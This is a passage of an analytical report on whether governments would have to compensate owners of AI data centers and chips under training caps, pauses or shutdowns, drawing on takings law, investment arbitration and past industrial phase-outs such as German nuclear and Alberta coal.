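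| Limit | Owner's loss, from the earlier estimates | Would the US government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cap, if customers do not absorb the spare chips | 19% to 35% of the equipment's value | Very unlikely |
| Two-year pause | 19% of the hypothetical data center's value | Unlikely |
| Permanent build freeze | 57% of the money spent on a half-built facility | Unlikely, with some exceptions |
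| Shutdown, chips switched off | 75% to 84% of the cost of a new site | Uncertain |
| Shutdown, chips destroyed | Nearly all of the accelerators' value | Quite possibly, at market value |

The share of value lost when chips are switched off depends on which property the court counts. An owner would want it to count only the accelerators, which would lose almost all their value. The government would want it to count the whole site, including a building that another company could use. *Andrus* favors the government here, because the Court insisted on viewing an owner's rights as a whole.

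The leading case for a pause is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), in which landowners around Lake Tahoe could not build for 32 months. They argued that the moratorium had removed all use of their land while it lasted. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that courts should apply the balancing test to such claims, partly because land recovers its value when a moratorium ends. Chips recover much less, since a two-year pause uses up 40% of a five-year life. An owner whose chips stood idle throughout could fairly argue that the case should not apply. The argument would be weaker if the pause stopped only training, because the owner could still use the chips to serve customers.

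A build freeze would probably produce the most sympathetic claimants, such as a developer that already has its permits and has poured concrete. Many American states protect a project from new zoning rules once the owner has spent heavily in reliance on a valid permit. That protection restrains local governments but not Congress, so a developer stopped by a federal freeze could use its permit only as evidence that it reasonably expected to finish.

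An owner's expectations depend on when it bought the property, and the Court in *Andrus* regarded the date of purchase as relevant. Most AI equipment is very new. Assuming a five-year life, chips bought in 2026 make up 64% of the remaining value of all AI chips, and the data center moratorium bill reached the Senate in March of that year. A bill with little chance of passing is weak evidence that a buyer should have expected a ban. Warnings in a company's own prospectus are better evidence, particularly when the company itself is asking for some of the regulation.

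The character of a limit could be used to argue for or against compensation. A safety rule that binds the whole industry looks like ordinary regulation. But in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court said compensation is meant to prevent the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should share. A shutdown would impose an enormous cost on perhaps a few dozen companies for everyone's benefit.

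### Danger and national security

A government could also argue that it owes nothing because the forbidden use was always dangerous. In an example from the *Lucas* opinion, a government could order the owner of a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault to remove it without compensation, because running it there was never lawful, even if nobody knew about the fault. New knowledge can change what counts as a nuisance. Officials who discovered that a kind of model was likely to cause a catastrophe might use the same argument against the company running it.

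*Lucas* limits this argument. A legislature cannot avoid payment simply by declaring a use harmful; it has to show that existing law would have forbidden the use. A court would probably also ask why other companies could continue doing the same thing, which makes the argument harder to use in defending a cap that permits models just below its threshold.

*Per Se Non-Takings* lists emergencies and national security among the grounds on which American courts have refused compensation outright. In 1942, for example, the US government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The owners lost their income for almost three years. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court found no taking, because the government had never occupied or used the mines. The order closely resembles a temporary shutdown of data centers, although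 a court might be less deferential to the government outside a world war.

### What Britain paid for when it banned handguns

European courts start from similar ideas but use a different test. The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. A state that deprives someone of property normally has to pay an amount reasonably related to its value. But a state that only controls how people use their property may not have to pay, provided the rule strikes a fair balance and does not place an excessive burden on one owner.

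Britain's handgun ban tested that distinction. In 1997, after a man with handguns killed 16 children and a teacher at a Scottish primary school in March 1996, Parliament banned private possession of almost all handguns. Owners had to surrender them, but the government paid compensation on terms described in the European Court of Human Rights' *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Limited v. the United Kingdom* (2000). An owner could take £150 for each large-calibre gun, or could claim either a listed price, set about 25% below average retail value, or the gun's own market value. Dealers could claim what each gun had cost them plus 25%. The scheme also covered accessories that had no practicable use with a lawful gun.

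The government paid nothing for lost business. Parliament approved a £150 million compensation package, according to The Independent, and gun owners' representatives complained that it ignored trading income and other assets. By early 1999 the government had paid about £67 million, including £22 million to some 1,500 dealers. According to an application reproduced by Lexploria, one shooting center had spent £130,000 converting its building. It received £1,000 for fixtures and sold the premises for £26,450.

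Ian Edgar, a wholesaler that had made 30% of its sales from handguns, received £890,000 for its stock and took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights for more. The company said it was claiming for goodwill, the value of an established business, rather than future profits. The judges thought that much of this goodwill was in fact future income. They held that future income becomes a possession only once someone has earned it or has an enforceable right to it, so the Convention does not protect it before then.

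The Court accepted that genuine goodwill could count as a possession but still rejected the claim. Britain had regulated guns since 1920, and increasingly strictly, so a dealer could not expect to go on selling any particular type. The company had kept its warehouse and offices, could sell other guns, and had received more than the wholesale value of its stock. The Court held that the handgun ban was a control on the use of the company's business and that the burden was not excessive. Similar claims also failed. In *Findlater v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights rejected one from a retailer who had paid £2,600 for his shop's goodwill four years before the ban.

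A government that applied the British terms to AI would pay for surrendered accelerators and perhaps for the networking built for them. For a new one-gigawatt site that cost $44 billion, the payment would be $20 billion to $24 billion. The owner would receive nothing for the building or for planned models. A training cap would not require owners to surrender anything, so even a government that followed the British example closely might pay nothing.

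AI companies have one argument that Ian Edgar lacked, which is that their industry has not faced 70 years of tightening controls. Europe has regulated large models only since the EU's AI Act of 2024, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but does not forbid them. A company that built a data center in 2022 could reasonably have expected to keep using it. Owners could also argue that a permanent shutdown makes their chips wholly unusable, which the European Court can treat as expropriation even if they keep the title. National constitutions may protect owners further, as Germany's did in its nuclear phase-out.

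### China

China's constitution lets the state expropriate or requisition private property in the public interest and requires it to compensate the owner. But Chinese courts do not strike down national laws for breaching the constitution, so the amount of compensation depends on ordinary legislation and on officials. The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 provides for fair, reasonable and timely compensation to foreign investors for expropriation.

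Chinese law has no close equivalent to a regulatory taking. The nearest provision is in the Administrative Licensing Law, which requires an agency to compensate a license holder for property losses if it changes or withdraws a valid license because the law or the circumstances have changed. A data center that lost its operating license might have a claim under this provision, but a lab that had expected permission to train a larger model would not yet hold a license. Much of China's AI computing belongs to state-owned companies, so compensation would partly move money from one public account to another.

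### Investment treaties and a mine that nobody built

In an investment treaty, countries promise to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host government before an international tribunal, usually of three arbitrators. The investor may argue that the government expropriated its property, directly or in effect, or that it failed to provide fair and equitable treatment, for example by breaking a specific promise. Successful claimants can sometimes recover profits that neither *Andrus* nor *Ian Edgar* would protect.

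*Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* shows how far an award can exceed what the investor spent. Tethyan, a joint venture between Barrick Gold and Antofagasta, explored a copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in western Pakistan. It had spent about $220 million when the provincial government refused it a mining lease in 2011. In 2019 a tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay about $4.1 billion in damages and $1.7 billion in interest. The total of $5.8 billion was almost as much as the $6 billion loan program the International Monetary Fund had approved for Pakistan that month.

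The tribunal calculated this sum using discounted cash flow, the present-value method described at the start. Its experts forecast the mine's output, metal prices and extraction costs for each year over more than five decades, then adjusted the forecasts for risk and discounted them to 2011. Pakistan objected that this method could not value a mine with no record of production. The tribunal answered that copper and gold have established markets, engineers had studied the deposit in detail, and the owners would have been able to finance and build the mine.

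Discounted cash flow produces large awards for unfinished projects because it is based on what a buyer would have paid for the opportunity. Suppose a developer has spent $200 million on a foreign data center that needs another $10 billion and would then be worth $13 billion. A tribunal that repaid costs would award $200 million, while one that used discounted cash flow could award $3 billion. The result is also very sensitive to the estimated value of the finished data center. If that estimate were 10% lower, the project's value would fall from $3 billion to $1.7 billion.

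AI developers would find it harder than Tethyan did to prove their forecasts, because copper has traded for centuries and GPU rental has no reliable price for 2035. Tribunals have often refused to use discounted cash flow for businesses with no record of profits. In *Metalclad v. Mexico* (2000), for example, a town had prevented a landfill from opening, and the tribunal awarded Metalclad about $16.7 million, based on what the company had invested. The owner of an operating data center with a long lease to a solvent tenant would have a much better chance of recovering future income, because the lease sets that income.

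### What a government could say in its defense

*Tethyan* also differed from an AI limit in that Pakistan had encouraged one company and then turned it away, whereas a limit would apply to everyone. Tribunals generally accept that a state may pass a genuine, non-discriminatory public safety law without paying every investor it harms. On that basis, the United States defeated a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a fuel additive in *Methanex* (2005), and Uruguay defeated the tobacco company Philip Morris over cigarette packaging in 2016. Many newer treaties state that such laws amount to expropriation only in rare circumstances. The defense would be weaker for a country that had attracted a data center with a written promise not to change the rules.

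Some treaties have an exception for essential security. The one in the US trade agreement with South Korea is unusually strong, because if either government invokes it in a case, the tribunal must find that it applies. A government without such a clause could plead necessity under general international law, but it would have to show that the limit was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger, and that it had not contributed to that danger. A country that had subsidized its AI industry for years might fail on the last point.

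Companies cannot easily acquire treaty protection at the last minute. Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong while Australia was planning plain cigarette packaging, then sued under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. The tribunal dismissed the case in 2015 as an abuse of process because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company restructured. An AI company that moved its data centers to a Singapore subsidiary today would face the same objection.

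A government may also settle an award with something other than cash. When Pakistan settled with Tethyan's owners in 2022, Antofagasta received $900 million and left the project, while Barrick took half of the revived project.

### Which AI investments a treaty could cover

Most AI equipment would have no treaty protection. About 72% of it, by computing power, is in the United States, and American companies own most of that. A company generally cannot use a treaty against its own government. Many of the foreigners who finance American AI have no suitable treaty either. Neither Japan, the home of SoftBank, nor the United Arab Emirates has a treaty that would let its investors take the United States to arbitration. South Korean and Singaporean investors do have that right. It could help Samsung if a limit on chip production idled its factory in Texas, although the security exception would be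 a serious obstacle. It could also help the Singapore state fund GIC, which owns shares in Anthropic.

The more promising claims concern the roughly $230 billion of data centers outside the United States and China, but protection depends on the owner's nationality. Johor, in Malaysia, has one of the world's largest AI sites, and the United States has no investment treaty with Malaysia. A Japanese owner could use the Trans-Pacific trade agreement, which both Japan and Malaysia have joined. An American company might qualify through a Singapore subsidiary if the subsidiary does substantial business in Singapore and the company set it up well before the dispute.

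Shares and loans often count as investments too, so a foreign lender might have a claim even if the company that runs the data center does not. An undelivered order for chips is much less likely to qualify, because tribunals usually treat a simple sale of goods as trade rather than investment.

Governments could reduce their exposure to investment treaty claims when they negotiate a limit. An international limit would need the agreement of largely the same countries that signed the investment treaties, and they could agree that complying with the limit does not breach those treaties. Investors would dispute any attempt to remove rights they already had, particularly under treaties that protect existing investments for 10 or 20 years after termination.

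### The day on which the property is valued

A government that has to pay must decide which day's price to use. The general American rule, which the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in the raisin case, is to use the market value at the time of the taking. But months of debate may lower that price before a limit takes effect.

Suppose the hypothetical data center is worth $12 billion if there will never be a limit and $5 billion under one. A buyer who sees a 10% chance of a limit would pay $11.3 billion, and one who sees a 90% chance would pay $5.7 billion. The owner's loss is the same in both cases, but if the government must cover the fall to $5 billion, it owes $6.3 billion using the first price and $0.7 billion using the second.

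Legal systems have ways to stop a government from benefiting this way. When an American government buys land for a project, courts ignore price changes that the project itself caused, a rule that goes back to *United States v. Miller* (1943). Many investment treaties likewise base compensation on the value immediately before the expropriation and exclude any change that occurred because the plan had become known. Under either rule, the data center's owner could argue for the full $7 billion. The two sides would then dispute which earlier events were part of the plan. For example, they might disagree about whether a fall in the property's value was caused by the moratorium bill of March 2026 or by better chips.

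Britain based compensation for handguns on their market value on October 16, 1996, the day it announced its response to the school shooting. It used the same date for small-calibre pistols, even though it banned them later. Owners of larger-calibre guns qualified only if they possessed them, or had a contract to buy them, by that day, so nobody could profit from the scheme by buying cheap guns after the announcement.

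An early valuation date would need an adjustment for AI chips, which lose value much faster than guns. If a law based payments on prices at the end of 2026 but let owners use their equipment for another year, it would pay them for about $250 billion of ordinary depreciation. The British rule on contracts would also be expensive to copy. Technology companies have signed purchase commitments worth $1.9 trillion, and a scheme that covered every chip on order would reward them for accepting chips they were no longer allowed to run.

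## What past phase-outs paid

Governments that closed earlier industries have often paid more than the law required. Several paid owners of existing businesses for income that their plants, farms or contracts would have earned, despite the common view that governments pay for physical assets and rarely for lost expectations. Governments have rarely paid for growth that had not yet begun.

| What the government closed or restricted | What owners received | Basis of the payment |
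|---|---|---|
| Alberta's coal power, by 2030 | C$1.36 billion | Book value of units that could have run longer |
| German nuclear reactors, after 2011 | €2.4 billion | Mostly electricity the owners could no longer generate |
| German lignite power, by 2038 | Up to €4.35 billion | Lost profits and the costs of closing early |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals in developing countries | More than $4 billion since 1991 | Agreed extra costs of conversion |
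| Danish mink farms, 2020 | Up to 18.8 billion kroner (about $3 billion) | Animals, equipment and about ten years of income |
| US tobacco quotas, 2004 | About $9.6 billion | A fixed price per pound of quota |
| US electricity monopolies, 1990s | No agreed national total | Book value or lost revenue |
| Kansas breweries, 1881 | Nothing | |
| Dutch coal power, by 2030 | €52.5 million for one plant | Very short notice |
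| Chinese tutoring and crypto mining, 2021 | Nothing | |
| Nvidia's H20 sales to China, 2025 | Nothing | |

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample. Closures without compensation probably attract less attention, so the table may make payment look more common than it is.

### Alberta's coal plants

In November 2015 the Canadian province of Alberta decided to end emissions from coal power by 2030. Twelve of its 18 generating units were due to close or switch to gas by then anyway, according to *Alberta inks $1.36bn deal with three firms to shut down coal plants*. The other six could have run longer, the newest until 2061.

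Alberta asked Terry Boston, who had run one of North America's largest electricity markets, to work out what to pay. He recommended voluntary payments based on the net book value of the units that could have operated after 2030. According to Westmoreland Coal Company's *Notice of Arbitration and Statement of Claim* (2018), the resulting contracts would pay Capital Power C$734 million, TransAlta C$558 million and ATCO C$66 million, each in 14 equal yearly payments.

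Spreading the payments over 14 years made them worth much less than C$1.36 billion. Capkun (2016) reported in *$1.1 billion in off-coal transition payments for ATCO, Capital and TransAlta* that Alberta valued the payments at C$1.1 billion in 2016 dollars and funded them from its price on industrial carbon emissions. That valuation implies a discount rate of about 3%. At the 10% rate used for the hypothetical data center, the payments were worth about C$0.7 billion.

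The rule was generous in another respect, because Alberta apparently deducted nothing for what the plants would be worth after conversion to gas. A calculation of stranded value would subtract that amount. The companies kept their sites and could burn gas there instead, as one of them explained in testimony on openparliament.ca. They expected to spend between C$25 million and C$60 million to convert each unit.

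Alberta may not have needed to pay. TransAlta said in October 2015 that its plan for leaving coal required no payment for stranded capital. The Narwhal cites a report by the Pembina Institute, an environmental think tank, which found that all but two plants would have earned a fair return by 2030. But private companies build Alberta's power plants at their own risk, and the province needed those companies to replace the coal units. Boston argued that paying would protect investors' confidence.

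The long notice also reduced compensation, because book value falls every year. The effect would be much stronger for AI chips. If chips last five years and a limit is announced five years ahead, every chip in use at the announcement would have no book value by the time the limit took effect. Under Alberta's rule, compensation would then cover only buildings and electrical equipment.

### The coal mine that got nothing

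Alberta paid nothing to Westmoreland, an American company that owned all or part of three coal mines in the province. The mines had been dug to supply the power plants next to them, and they had no other customers because they had no railway and their coal was too poor to export at a profit. Westmoreland had bought its stakes in 2014 as part of a larger purchase, partly because federal rules allowed coal plants to run for 50 years.

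The company complained that Alberta had compensated three local businesses but not the only American one. Two of the three also owned interests in mines. *Canada's Memorial on Jurisdiction* (2023) states that the policy addressed emissions from power plants and took no position on mining, but the policy still affected a mine whose only customer was closing.

No tribunal ruled on the merits of the dispute. Westmoreland withdrew its first claim in 2019, after selling the mines. The buyer then claimed $470 million (Law360, *Canada Escapes Claim Over Plan To Phase Out Coal*), but a tribunal dismissed the claim in 2022 for lack of jurisdiction. Westmoreland filed a new claim that year. The Government of Canada's *NAFTA* page records that another tribunal dismissed it in December 2024 because the company had filed too late and no longer had a qualifying investment. The tribunal also ordered Westmoreland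 to pay Canada's costs. Selling a stranded data center could similarly leave both the seller and the buyer unable to sue.

Westmoreland's position resembles that of a chipmaker under an AI limit. A government might pay cloud companies for chips they can no longer use but pay Nvidia nothing, even though its future sales depend on those companies. Nvidia would at least have other products to sell.

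### Germany's nuclear exit

In 2002 Germany passed a law under which each nuclear reactor would close once it had generated a fixed allowance of electricity. Owners could transfer unused allowances between reactors. In late 2010 a new government increased the allowances, which gave the reactors about 12 more years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, parliament cancelled the increase and set a closing date for every reactor.

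The owners of Germany's reactors sought about €19 billion, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. They won a right to compensation, but for much less than they had claimed. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the reactors. It also allowed parliament to cancel the extra operating years it had granted in 2010 without paying for the lost electricity. Parliament had granted those years as a matter of energy policy, and it could respond to Fukushima even without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous.

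The 2002 allowances had stronger protection because they were themselves a form of compensation. They gave owners who had lost the right to run reactors indefinitely time to recover their investment and earn a profit. The new closing dates left Vattenfall and RWE with 81,000 to 88,000 gigawatt-hours of allowances they could not use, about eight and a half years of output from one reactor, while their competitors E.ON and EnBW could use all of theirs. The judges required the government to correct this with money, longer operating times or a workable way to sell the allowances. They said a payment could be adequate without covering the full value.

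Owners could also recover money they had spent on their reactors because of the 2010 extension, but only if they had spent it between parliament's vote for the extension and the government's announcement of a moratorium after Fukushima, less than five months later. Anyone who had invested earlier, relying on a coalition agreement or a draft law, had done so at their own risk.

Parliament offered up to €1 billion in 2018, but the court found the new law inadequate in 2020 (World Nuclear News, *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*). The government and the four companies settled in March 2021. The government agreed to pay €2,285 million for electricity the companies could no longer generate and €142.5 million for wasted investments, according to the environment ministry's summary, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*.

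| Company | Loss claimed or estimated | Payment from the government | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| E.ON | €8 billion | €42.5 million | 0.5% |
| RWE | About €6 billion (analysts' estimate) | €880 million | 15% |
| Vattenfall | €4.7 billion | €1,425 million | 30% |
| EnBW | No figure | €80 million | |

About 94% of the money was therefore for lost output, not for sunk cost. The calculation was simple:

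payment = electricity the owner could no longer generate × €33.22 per megawatt-hour

For RWE's 25.9 million megawatt-hours, that came to €860 million. The price was well above what another owner, E.ON, would pay. E.ON still had reactors that could use some of Vattenfall's allowance, and it agreed to buy 13 million megawatt-hours at €13.92 each. The government paid Vattenfall the remaining €19.30 per megawatt-hour. The settlement also ended all the lawsuits, including a pending arbitration, so part of the higher price may have been payment for ending them.

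The German case suggests that a gradual AI limit could expose a government to compensation claims. Suppose a government softens a training cap by promising each lab a fixed amount of training over ten years, then withdraws the promise after three. Under the German court's reasoning, the labs would have a good claim to compensation for the unused amount, because it was part of the original bargain. Their claim would be much weaker for any increase the government had later granted for political reasons.

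### How German lignite owners were paid for profits

Germany's coal exit cost the government more than its nuclear exit, and this time the government negotiated before it legislated. In 2020 it agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion to close, in stages by 2038, their plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. A cabinet paper by the German federal government (2020) limited the compensation to plants that would close by 2030. Owners of plants with later closing dates would have had more time to prepare.

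Under a book-value rule, RWE would have received far less. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2023) reports that 14 of RWE's 16 units would have no book value left when they closed. The other two would have a combined book value of about €570 million in 2030. Many of the units had opened in the 1960s and 1970s, but they could still earn money because their fuel was cheap.

The Commission had to approve the payments because European Union rules restrict subsidies to companies. It objected to the forecasts of forgone profits, though not to compensation for forgone profits as such. Some forecasts ran to 2061 and assumed that plants would operate for up to 70 years. Germany had also left out the fixed costs of the mines, which made the lost profits look larger.

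Germany replaced the forecasts with a much shorter calculation. For units that had closed or would soon close, it counted less than three years of profits after closure. It estimated those profits from futures prices, at which traders were already buying and selling electricity and carbon permits for later delivery. RWE could have secured its profit in advance by trading at those prices. Germany then subtracted the effect that keeping the plants open would have had on electricity prices. Discounted at 7.5% a year, the forgone profits came to €2.2 billion in 2022 terms, compared with compensation of €1.7 billion.

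Germany had agreed to the €2.6 billion payment years earlier and needed this calculation to show that it was not too high. An energy crisis raised the new figures, as the average price of electricity in Germany went from €30.50 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.40 in 2022. RWE's lost profits would probably have looked much smaller at 2020 prices. An AI company's estimate of its lost income would likewise be higher if it were made during a shortage of computing power.

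In 2022 RWE also agreed to close three of its newest units eight years early, in 2030, for no extra money. In return it could run two older units for another 15 months while prices were high. A government can thus compensate a company by letting it operate for longer instead of giving it cash, but this would be hard to do under an AI limit imposed because governments thought further operation was dangerous.

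LEAG's payment followed a different method. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* says the company is first paid for the fixed costs of closing early, such as supporting workers and restoring the mines. Officials will calculate lost profits only when each plant closes. The economy ministry expected to pay about €1.2 billion for fixed costs and €550 million for lost profits, according to World Energy. Later payments could run until 2042, but only if the regulator confirms the losses, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU releases funds for coal phase-out*.

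Waiting to calculate compensation avoids paying for profits that would never have existed. This works for LEAG because Germany will still have an electricity market after the plants close, so officials can see what the plants' output would have sold for. After a worldwide shutdown of AI, there would be no such price for computing. Under a training cap, inference would still have a price, but chips moved from training to inference would have lowered it.

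Owners of hard coal plants got a less generous offer. Germany held yearly auctions from 2020 to 2026, in which owners named the payment they wanted for closing. Anyone who held out risked a compulsory closure between 2027 and 2038 without compensation, which gave owners a reason to ask for less. The government did not use auctions for lignite, partly because RWE and LEAG controlled 90% of the capacity and would have faced little competition. The same problem would arise with AI chips, because a few companies own most of them.

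Lexxion's *The European Commission's Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case* argues that the Commission gave too little weight to the risk that a government closes plants and later loses in court. Germany had already faced this risk in its nuclear phase-out. A negotiated payment can cost less than a lawsuit, even if it exceeds what the law requires. RWE and LEAG gave up their right to sue in return for their payments.

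### Conversion costs, mink and tobacco

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best precedent for an international limit. Developing countries were reluctant to join without help, so in 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it, and it covers developing countries' agreed incremental costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to replace its equipment to use a safer coolant, the fund pays the cost of the change minus any savings. It does not pay for sales the factory might have made with the old coolant.

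The fund also set a cut-off date so that nobody could build a factory in order to be paid to convert it. For the first group of chemicals, it excluded capacity installed after July 25, 1995. The fund paid some producers to close down altogether. In 2013 it agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end production of a later group of chemicals, and China agreed to retire its idle factories as well.

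For AI, incremental cost would mean the cost of converting a training site into an inference site, including monitoring equipment. That cost could be small. The concept is of little help under a shutdown, because accelerators have almost no other use.

Denmark was far more generous to its mink farmers. In November 2020 the government ordered them to kill all their mink, around 15 million animals, after a mutated form of the coronavirus spread from mink to people. It soon admitted that it had no legal authority to make farmers kill healthy animals outside the infected areas. In January 2021 the government and several other parties agreed on compensation of up to 18.8 billion kroner. Farmers would receive money for their animals, the remaining value of their buildings and equipment, and the income they would have earned over about ten years. Feed producers and other businesses that depended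 heavily on mink could also claim compensation, unlike Westmoreland in Alberta.

Denmark's payments to farmers are the clearest exception to the view that governments do not pay for lost expectations. The farmers had received no notice, and the government had broken the law, which weakened its bargaining position. But even Denmark paid only for lost income from existing farms, not planned ones.

The US tobacco buyout paid for a right to future income that the government had created. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had limited how much tobacco each farm could sell and had kept prices high. Owners could rent out their quotas or sell them with the land. Congress ended the system in 2004 and paid quota owners $7 for each pound of quota and active growers $3, in ten yearly installments. A presidential commission had suggested $8 and $4 three years earlier. A levy on tobacco manufacturers and importers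 covered the cost, and farmers could keep growing tobacco, now without a limit.

At a 10% discount rate, the owner's $7 was worth about $4.30 at the start. The payment did not depend on what the owner had paid for the quota, and many families had held their quotas since the government first gave them out for free. A government that issued tradable permits for AI training might face a similar demand for compensation when it withdrew them.

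### The lost-revenue formula for American utilities

American utilities were compensated for their losses from competition mainly through their customers' bills. When a town became able to buy cheaper power elsewhere, its utility lost the revenue meant to pay for its power plants.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity, dealt with this in *Order No. 888* in 1996. A departing wholesale customer, such as a town that bought power in bulk, could have to pay

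stranded cost = (expected yearly revenue − yearly market value of the released power) × length of the obligation

Expected revenue was based on what the customer had paid over the previous three years. The length of the obligation was the number of years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep serving that customer. If a town paid $50 million a year for power that would now sell for $35 million, and the utility could have expected to serve it for six more years, the charge was $15 million a year for six years, or $90 million before discounting.

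This is the basic formula for stranded value with a time limit, and the result depends heavily on the time limit chosen. The hypothetical data center loses $1.31 billion of income a year under a limit on frontier AI. If its tenant had one year left on the lease, the formula would give $1.3 billion. With five years left, it would give $6.6 billion, or $5 billion in present value.

The federal rule applied only to wholesale contracts signed by July 11, 1994, that did not already set an exit fee. Regulators expected utilities to protect themselves in later contracts. The states decided what retail customers would pay, and many used book value minus market value instead.

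The early forecasts are difficult to compare with what utilities eventually recovered. Most of the forecasts, which ranged from $100 billion to $200 billion, assumed that competition would spread nationwide. Only about half of the states passed laws to open their retail markets, and several of those changed course after California's power crisis in 2000 and 2001. Some of the predicted loss also never occurred, because many plants sold for more than book value.

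CenterPoint Energy in Houston shows how much stranded costs can depend on when the assets are valued. It sold its power plants in 2004 in a deal worth $3.65 billion, and regulators let it collect about $2.3 billion of stranded costs from customers, an amount that litigation later increased. In 2005 the buyers agreed to resell the business to NRG Energy for about $5.8 billion plus its debts, largely because natural gas had become more expensive and the coal and nuclear plants more profitable. If the plants had been valued a year later, the loss charged to customers might have been much smaller.

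### Closures without compensation

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, four years before the state banned the production of alcohol. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and at most $2,500 for anything else, so the ban removed at least three quarters of its value. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because the state was preventing a use of property that it considered harmful and had not taken the brewery for itself. The industry later received a year's notice of national Prohibition but no compensation.

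Mugler's loss is close to the 75% to 84% that the owner of a new data center would lose if a shutdown left its chips switched off. He also had a lawful, operating business, so having assets in use is not enough to secure compensation.

The Netherlands banned coal power in 2019 and gave its newest plants until the end of 2029. RWE, which had opened one of them in 2015, sought €1.4 billion in arbitration. In 2022 a court in The Hague rejected claims by RWE and another German company, Uniper. It found that the owners could have foreseen tighter climate policy when they invested, and that ten years gave them time to recover some of their money or switch to burning wood. Vattenfall did receive €52.5 million for its older Hemweg plant in Amsterdam, which had to close within months under the same law.

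In July 2021, China ordered companies that taught school subjects after hours to become nonprofits and barred them from raising money on the stock market. It gave hardly any notice and paid them nothing. Shares in the tutoring company New Oriental fell 54% in New York in one day, and those of its rival TAL fell 71%. New Oriental's founder later said the company had dismissed 60,000 people and spent about 20 billion yuan on refunds, severance pay and ending leases. Much of that spending resembles what an AI company would still owe under a limit.

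China's ban on cryptocurrency mining did less permanent damage to the owners of mining machines. Before the ban, China had more than 40% of the computing power used to mine bitcoin. Many owners shipped their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, so the equipment kept much of its value. A national limit on AI might have a similar result if owners could export their hardware, but an international agreement would prevent them from avoiding the limit that way.

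Nvidia's H20 is the most direct precedent for AI chips. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with earlier US export limits. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments, but recorded a smaller charge of $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the next.

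The government did not compensate Nvidia for the chips or the lost sales. In the summer it agreed to let some sales resume, but wanted 15% of the revenue in return. Nvidia also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, so an accounting charge can overstate the final loss. The case suggests that chipmakers should expect little help when a government restricts sales for national security and has already tightened the rules several times. It is weaker evidence of how a government would treat a cloud company that owns chips and has been using them lawfully.

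Local governments in the United States have also stopped some data centers. Their moratoria usually bar officials from approving new projects for several months or a year, and often exempt projects that already have permits. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, just after a developer withdrew a large proposal there. No developer is known to have received compensation under the moratoria adopted through 2026, though private settlements could easily go unreported. These developers had mostly spent money on land, studies and lawyers, not on chips, so the lack of payment is weak evidence of how governments would treat an operating site.

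### One data center under six rules

The amount an owner receives can depend more on the choice of compensation rule than on the size of the loss. The hypothetical data center has a book value of $8 billion, and a limit would cut its market value from $12 billion to $5 billion. The table shows roughly what its owner would receive if the limit took effect without notice.

| Rule | Payment |
|---|---|
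| No compensation, as in Kansas | $0 |
| Book value minus market value, as in many US states | $3.0 billion |
| Three years of lost income, as for RWE | $3.3 billion |
| Lost revenue for five years, as in the federal formula | $5.0 billion |
| Up to ten years of lost income, as in Denmark | $7.0 billion |
| Full book value with no deduction, as apparently in Alberta | $8.0 billion |

Alberta's rule pays the most here, even though it excludes future profits. The owner would receive $8 billion and keep a site worth $5 billion. To cover sunk cost without overpaying, a government would have to subtract what the site could still earn.

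Limiting compensation to three years of lost income covers more of the loss for chips than for power plants, because chips have less life left. Three years is a small part of the remaining life that Germany first claimed for RWE's plants. For the data center, which has eight years left, three years of income covers 47% of the loss, and for chips with two years left it would cover all of it.

None of the six rules would pay for the $8 billion that investors expected from data centers the company had not yet built.

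### What makes payment likely

An existing operation comes closest to being a requirement for compensation. Every government in these cases that paid for lost income paid for income from something that already existed, whether a reactor, a farm, a quota or a customer. Germany paid nothing for the electricity its reactors would have generated under the 2010 extension, although a law had granted the owners that output. The large treaty award for an unbuilt mine in Pakistan is an exception, but an international tribunal imposed it on the government. By this standard, owners of working chips have a plausible claim, but shareholders who paid for future models have almost none.

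Specific encouragement from the state helps a company's case for compensation more than general approval does. The German court protected investments made in the few months after parliament extended the reactors' lives, and American utilities had built plants to supply customers they were legally obliged to serve. The Dutch plants and Nvidia had only general approval: the plants had all the permits they needed, and Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the government's own rules. A company that built a data center under a signed government agreement would therefore have a stronger case than one that relied on officials' praise for AI.

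Advance notice reduces compensation more consistently than anything else, at least in democracies. Hemweg had less notice than the other Dutch plants, and long notice explains why Germany could plan to close hard coal plants after 2026 without compensation. With AI, a government acting on an urgent danger may not be able to wait several years, and companies could use the notice period to train the models the limit was meant to prevent.

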